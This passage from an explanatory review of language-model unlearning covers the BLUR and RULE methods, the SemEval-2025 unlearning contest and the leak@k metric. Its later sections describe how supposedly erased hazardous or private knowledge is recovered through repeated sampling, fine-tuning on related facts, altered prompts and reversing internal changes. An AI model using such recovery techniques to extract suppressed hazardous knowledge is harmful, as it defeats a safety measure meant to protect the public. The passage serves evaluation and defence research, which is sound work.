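BLUR (Bi-Level UnleaRning) also starts from the conflict between the forget and retain losses. Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked the gradients of both losses while NPO ran on MUSE's news articles. The gradients pointed in broadly opposite directions for most of the run, so a step that improved one loss tended to worsen the other. Changing the fixed weight λ between the losses did not remove the conflict, and the combined update kept switching between favoring forgetting and favoring retention.

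BLUR gives forgetting priority. Its lower level finds every set of weights that minimizes the forget loss, and its upper level picks the one with the lowest retain loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this suits cases where the law or a safety risk requires removal, and preserving the model's usefulness comes second.

They illustrate the difference with a single number θ. Let the retain loss be (θ − 2)² and the forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|. The forget loss has its lowest value, 2, everywhere between −1 and 1. The retain loss is lowest at θ = 2, so the bi-level answer is the nearest permitted point, θ = 1.

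A weighted sum gives a different answer for some weights. With λ now multiplying the forget loss, the problem is to minimize

(θ − 2)² + λ × (|θ − 1| + |θ + 1|)

For λ below 1, the solution is θ = 2 − λ. A weight of λ = 0.5 gives θ = 1.5, where the forget loss is 3 and forgetting is incomplete. For λ of 1 or more, the solution is θ = 1, the same as the bi-level answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that a very large λ would allow any value between −1 and 1, but the retain loss still makes θ = 1 the solution for every finite λ. A large enough weight therefore works in this example, but in a language model nobody knows in advance how large it must be, and there may be no single weight that works throughout training.

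Like Hong's earlier two-timescale algorithm, BLUR works on both levels at every step:

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ / ‖∇f‖²) × ∇f

new θ = θ − η × u

Here η is the step size, γ sets the strength of forgetting, and ⟨∇f, ∇r⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the gradients conflict. The last term of u removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. The remainder is perpendicular to the forget gradient, so a small step along it leaves the forget loss almost unchanged. The term γ∇f lowers the forget loss.

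Suppose a model has two weights, with a forget gradient of (1, 0) and a retain gradient of (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), and a step against it raises the forget loss. BLUR removes the −2 from the retain gradient, which leaves (0, 1), and with γ = 1 it adds the forget gradient to get (1, 1). A step against that direction lowers the forget loss but slightly raises the retain loss, because BLUR prioritizes forgetting.

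In the news experiment, BLUR with NPO's forget loss first drove word-for-word recall to zero, then gradually recovered knowledge from the retain set. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues combined it with the losses from both RMU and NPO:

| Method | Biology accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| BLUR-RMU | 26.9% | 57.0% |
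| NPO | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| BLUR-NPO | 27.6% | 48.4% |

With RMU's losses, BLUR brought biology accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The improvement over NPO looks larger but is harder to interpret, because the NPO baseline was weak. Fan and colleagues reached 26% biology accuracy and 44% on MMLU with NPO on the same model. Compared with that version, BLUR-NPO scores about four points higher on MMLU, with slightly less forgetting. The two versions in the table also used different step sizes and values of NPO's parameter β, so the update rule may not account for the whole gap.

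On TOFU, BLUR-NPO came much closer than NPO to the retrained model. Its forget quality was 0.80, against 0.40 for NPO, when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, and 0.91 against 0.08 when it had to forget 10%. It was also slightly more useful in both cases. On MUSE's news articles, it kept less knowledge of the forget set than NPO (29.0 against 43.9) and more of the retain set (46.7 against 37.5). Normalized gradient difference, the earlier method from Hong and his Amazon colleagues that scales both gradients to the same length, came second on retention with 41.8 and scored 35.7 on the forget set.

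However, forgetting more than the retrained model can be a fault. The retrained model still scored 20.8 for word-for-word recall of the news articles, probably because some phrases are easy to predict, while BLUR-NPO scored zero. MUSE also has a privacy score, which is zero when a model shows no more sign of having seen the articles than the retrained model does. BLUR-NPO scored 109.5, almost the same as NPO's 109.4, so putting forgetting first didn't improve this score.

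Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test BLUR against relearning, and their theory does not address it. They prove that the forget gradient approaches zero if the losses are smooth and bounded and the step sizes are suitable. With NPO's loss, the gradient can also approach zero because the model has suppressed the answers, a state that Yin and colleagues link to easy relearning. BLUR accepts any forget loss, so a developer could in principle use it with SAM's loss.

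## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether the knowledge is gone

Researchers usually test an unlearning method on public data that they could also use to tune it. SemEval-2025 Task 4, a contest that Hong helped organize, tested methods on data that the entrants had never seen. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 submissions from 24 teams.

The contest's benchmark, LUME, contains 393 invented short stories, 405 biographies of invented people and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The invented biographies include fake Social Security numbers, phone numbers and addresses. The organizers used invented stories because a model can learn about a famous book from many other sources. Even if unlearning removes the influence of the Harry Potter novels, for example, the model may still be able to describe the plot because it was also trained on Wikipedia.

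The organizers trained two versions of OLMo, an open language model, to memorize all three kinds of text, one with 1 billion parameters (weights) and one with 7 billion. About half the documents formed the forget set and the rest the retain set. A team with both sets could have cheated by retraining the original OLMo on the retain set alone. To prevent this, the organizers had teams develop their methods on a public portion of the data and submit code, which the organizers ran on a hidden portion within a time limit.

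### How the contest scored forgetting

The final score is the mean of three numbers. The first, the task aggregate, is the harmonic mean of 12 measurements. For each kind of text, the organizers checked whether the model could complete a document and answer questions about it, in both the forget set and the retain set. A single bad result pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. Eleven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.83 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

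The second number comes from membership inference, a test that tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on. The organizers compared its losses on forgotten Wikipedia biographies with its losses on similar biographies it had not seen. The test's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the score is

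1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The third number is accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The top two entries for the 7-billion-parameter model show how the parts combine, and SHA256 shows why the organizers also needed a minimum MMLU score:

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
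| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

AILS-NTUA used gradient difference on small sets of added weights, working through the forget set in chunks mixed with a larger amount of retain data. ZJUKLAB trained two models with different settings, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merged them. SHA256 identified the first five layers as the most relevant and applied gradient difference to them.

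ZJUKLAB's model had stopped giving the forgotten answers, but a tester could still tell which biographies it had trained on. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was still in the weights. The score of 0.048 alone cannot establish that, because it corresponds to an AUC of either about 0.98 or about 0.02. The higher AUC would mean that the model still assigns the forgotten texts unusually high probability, while the lower would mean that it assigns them unusually low probability, perhaps because unlearning went too far. A tester could identify the texts in either case, by reversing the guess if the AUC is low, but only the high AUC suggests that the model retains them. Most other teams also scored close to zero on this measure.

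SHA256 had the highest mean, but its MMLU score was below the organizers' minimum of 0.371, three quarters of the original model's score. Without that minimum, a model that lost all its general knowledge would lose only about 0.08 from its final score, since the original model scored 0.494 on MMLU and guessing gives about 0.25. The winner, AILS-NTUA, scored at least 0.95 on all six forget measurements but only 0.49 on completing stories its model should have retained, and the model reportedly produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

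Outside language models, researchers often compare an unlearned model statistically with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that this was infeasible in their case. The Wikipedia biographies came from OLMo's original training data, so producing a true comparison model would have meant repeating the whole training run without them.

### Asking the same question many times

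The contest's knowledge test compared a model's reply to each question with the expected answer. But a language model can answer the same question in many ways. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer that never appears under greedy decoding can still appear in ordinary use.

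Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, first published in November 2025, measure this risk. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k randomly drawn answers to one question, from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals the forgotten answer), then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

E stands for the expected value, so leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. The researchers average it over all the questions. If every score is 0 or 1 and each answer leaks with probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 128 answers is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. The researchers draw 200 answers per question and average over every possible group of k, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single group.

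Averaging over one answer per question can hide how many questions are at risk of leaking. When the researchers switched from greedy decoding to random sampling, NPO's average leak rate on TOFU rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%. But questions that had seemed safe now leaked 10.7% of the time, while questions that had always leaked did so only 62.4% of the time. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, although many more questions were now at risk.

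Much of the leakage depends on the first revealing token. In one example from MUSE, the forgotten answer was the price of a driving test, £45.50. The model gave the digit 4 a probability of only about 18% after the pound sign, but it gave the final zero 86% after "£45.5". An unlearning method may therefore make the start of an answer unlikely and leave the rest almost intact.

Leakage also depends on the settings for random sampling. A higher temperature spreads the model's choices more evenly, while top-p limits them to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature. A company that serves a model through its own website could use a low top-p as a partial defense, but anyone who has the weights can change it.

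### What the retrained model reveals

The table shows results on TOFU for a small Llama model that had to forget 10% of the invented authors. Temperature and top-p were both set to 1. A language classifier checked whether each answer contained the fact the model was supposed to forget. The last column gives the average score on questions the model should still answer correctly.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Retain score |
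|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide only an "illusion" of forgetting, but their own control complicates this claim. The retrained model was trained without data on the forgotten authors, so it had no knowledge of them to leak. Yet with 128 attempts, it gave at least one answer that counted as correct for about 62% of the questions. Many TOFU questions are about details a model can guess, such as an author's gender or genre, and the classifier may also accept some wrong answers.

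A model's difference from the retrained model is therefore more informative than its raw score. At k = 128, the original model scores 0.264 above the retrained one. NPO removes just over half of that difference (0.141), and gradient difference removes about a fifth. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at both values of k, so its average score shows no sign of remaining knowledge.

An average can still hide leaks on particular questions. One question was to name an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The retrained model's most revealing answer out of 128 gave the wrong name, Amos Golan, while NPO's gave the right one, Moshe Ben-David. A full name is hard to guess, so this is good evidence that NPO left the fact in the model. BLUR-NPO avoided that leak but revealed another author's main subject, leadership, which the retrained model did not produce in 128 attempts. Comparing answers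 with the retrained model's question by question would show how common such cases are.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that repeated sampling revealed more leakage than greedy decoding but usually ranked the methods in the same order. Greedy tests can therefore still help researchers choose between methods, even though they understate how much a persistent user could extract.

On MUSE's news articles, leakage rose with k for every method tested, including NPO with sharpness-aware minimization, so resistance to small weight changes evidently did not prevent leaks through repeated questions. On WMDP's biology questions, RMU leaked more as k grew, but NPO did not. NPO appeared to succeed because it had damaged the model, which wrote gibberish when asked for a free-form answer. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it in more than 90% of cases.

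### RULE: training on the leaks

RULE, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, adds the model's own leaks to the forget set. It first runs an ordinary unlearning method for a few passes, then repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers each forget question and retain question many times, with random sampling.
2. A scoring program compares the answers with the correct ones. Forget answers that score above a threshold join the forget set, and a similar filter adds answers to the retain set.
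3. The unlearning method updates the weights using the enlarged sets.

The next round draws new answers from the updated model, so training adapts as the leaks change. AdvUnlearn similarly searches for a new prompt after each update, but RULE needs no separate attack because random sampling finds the leaks. An older remedy, which makes the model's answers less varied, had a leak@128 of 0.764, no better than NPO.

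On TOFU, RULE combined with gradient difference reduced leak@128 to 0.041 and had the highest retain score in the comparison. The next-lowest leak@128 was 0.149, from PMC, a method by other researchers that trains a model on its own preferred answers. PMC's retain score was only 0.235.

However, RULE's result is much lower than the ideal. A retrained model guesses correctly on 62% of the questions within 128 attempts, so a model that does so on only 4% must be avoiding the correct answers. If a question has two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, a user who knows about the unlearning could infer which answer it was trained to avoid. The TOFU test also uses the questions RULE trained on, so it provides little evidence about whether the protection extends to other ways of asking.

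The improvement on MUSE's news articles was smaller. RULE with NPO scored 0.15 for one answer and 0.68 for 128 answers, compared with 0.23 and 0.94 for NPO alone. BLUR-NPO leaked slightly less than RULE with NPO for one answer (0.12) but more for 128 (0.79). RULE with NPO also had a lower retain score (0.20) than NPO (0.30) and BLUR-NPO (0.24), so some of its added protection may have come from a loss of useful knowledge.

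### Evidence that unlearning hides knowledge

The case that unlearning mostly hides knowledge predates leak@k. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then tested them on other facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Because the fine-tuning could not have taught the models the answers to the test, most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

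Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether altered prompts could recover forgotten facts. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, applied four unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors. Under ordinary tests, three of the methods had a forget quality above 0.91, close to the retrained model's score of 1. With altered prompts, the recovery rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Microsoft Research presented the work on November 30, 2026, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

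Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain as guesses, and they show that at least some of the knowledge remained. One model that had undergone NPO repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Another correctly named the literary prize that an invented author had won.

The recovery rates are less reliable. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. When a person checked ten answers, the judge's verdict was right for seven. In one error, the judge gave 0.739 to an answer that made up an architect and a journalist as an author's parents, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues note that the judge's scores closely follow word overlap with the correct answers, but wrong answers can score high on word overlap too. Reisizadeh and colleagues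 give an example that named the wrong genre and still scored 0.8 because the rest of the sentence matched.

A retrained model that invented plausible answers might therefore also have a high recovery rate. Gupta and colleagues compare their unlearned models with the original but report no recovery rate for a retrained model, so the share of genuine recoveries is unknown. The rate also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked the questions in seven other languages without trying to overcome the unlearning, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks, although they used a different measure for that test.

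Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, 凤凰网 reports, some of the 23 unlearned models did little better than chance when they had to choose a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer, the correct answer still ranked first in 14 of the models for most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

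Some methods seem to disrupt the model's calculations when it reads text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, seem to let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. With two methods, reversing one internal change raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge was hidden than a low score on an altered prompt would be, because the researchers did not train the models on new facts. But WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so nobody knows how often a model with only general knowledge would rank the correct answer first.

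### Can better methods or better tests settle the question?

Some researchers object that many recovery tests cannot show what knowledge a model retained after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that these tests often add information to the model, making it hard to separate retained knowledge from what the test supplied. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case against attacks that feed a model artificial inputs instead of words. Such an input can take almost any value, so searching for one that produces the forgotten answer may itself supply that answer.

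The objection is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's test, which kept the test facts separate, and against leak@k, which involves only putting the original question to the model. The main weakness of leak@k is that it counts lucky guesses, but researchers can correct for those by comparing the results with a retrained model's. So the evidence that common methods leave knowledge behind does not depend on the tests that critics have challenged, although estimates of how much remains often do.

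The results for RULE support the more hopeful view that better training objectives can close the gap. Earlier methods trained on one fixed answer to each question, which would explain why other answers survived. Margin Calibration, which continues unlearning after a model has suppressed the key words, also reduced relearning. But these methods succeeded against the kinds of leak they were designed to stop. AdvUnlearn resisted altered prompts but failed when an attacker bypassed the text. To show that RULE removes knowledge, researchers would need to test it with relearning and with questions it did not train on, and compare the results with those of a retrained model.

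The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes forgetting from suppressed behavior. It also notes that the common benchmarks use fixed questions, whereas an attacker who knows how a developer unlearned a model can adapt their attack.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods into three families by whether they push the model's outputs away from the forgotten data, disrupt its internal representations, or train it to reject certain requests. Suppression may be enough for safety, but a request to erase personal data requires a model that behaves like one retrained without that data.

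RULE's leak@128 of 0.041 would be excellent if the model were unlearning instructions for making a weapon, where fewer correct guesses are better. For personal data, the target is the retrained model's 0.622, so a score far below that is also a failure.
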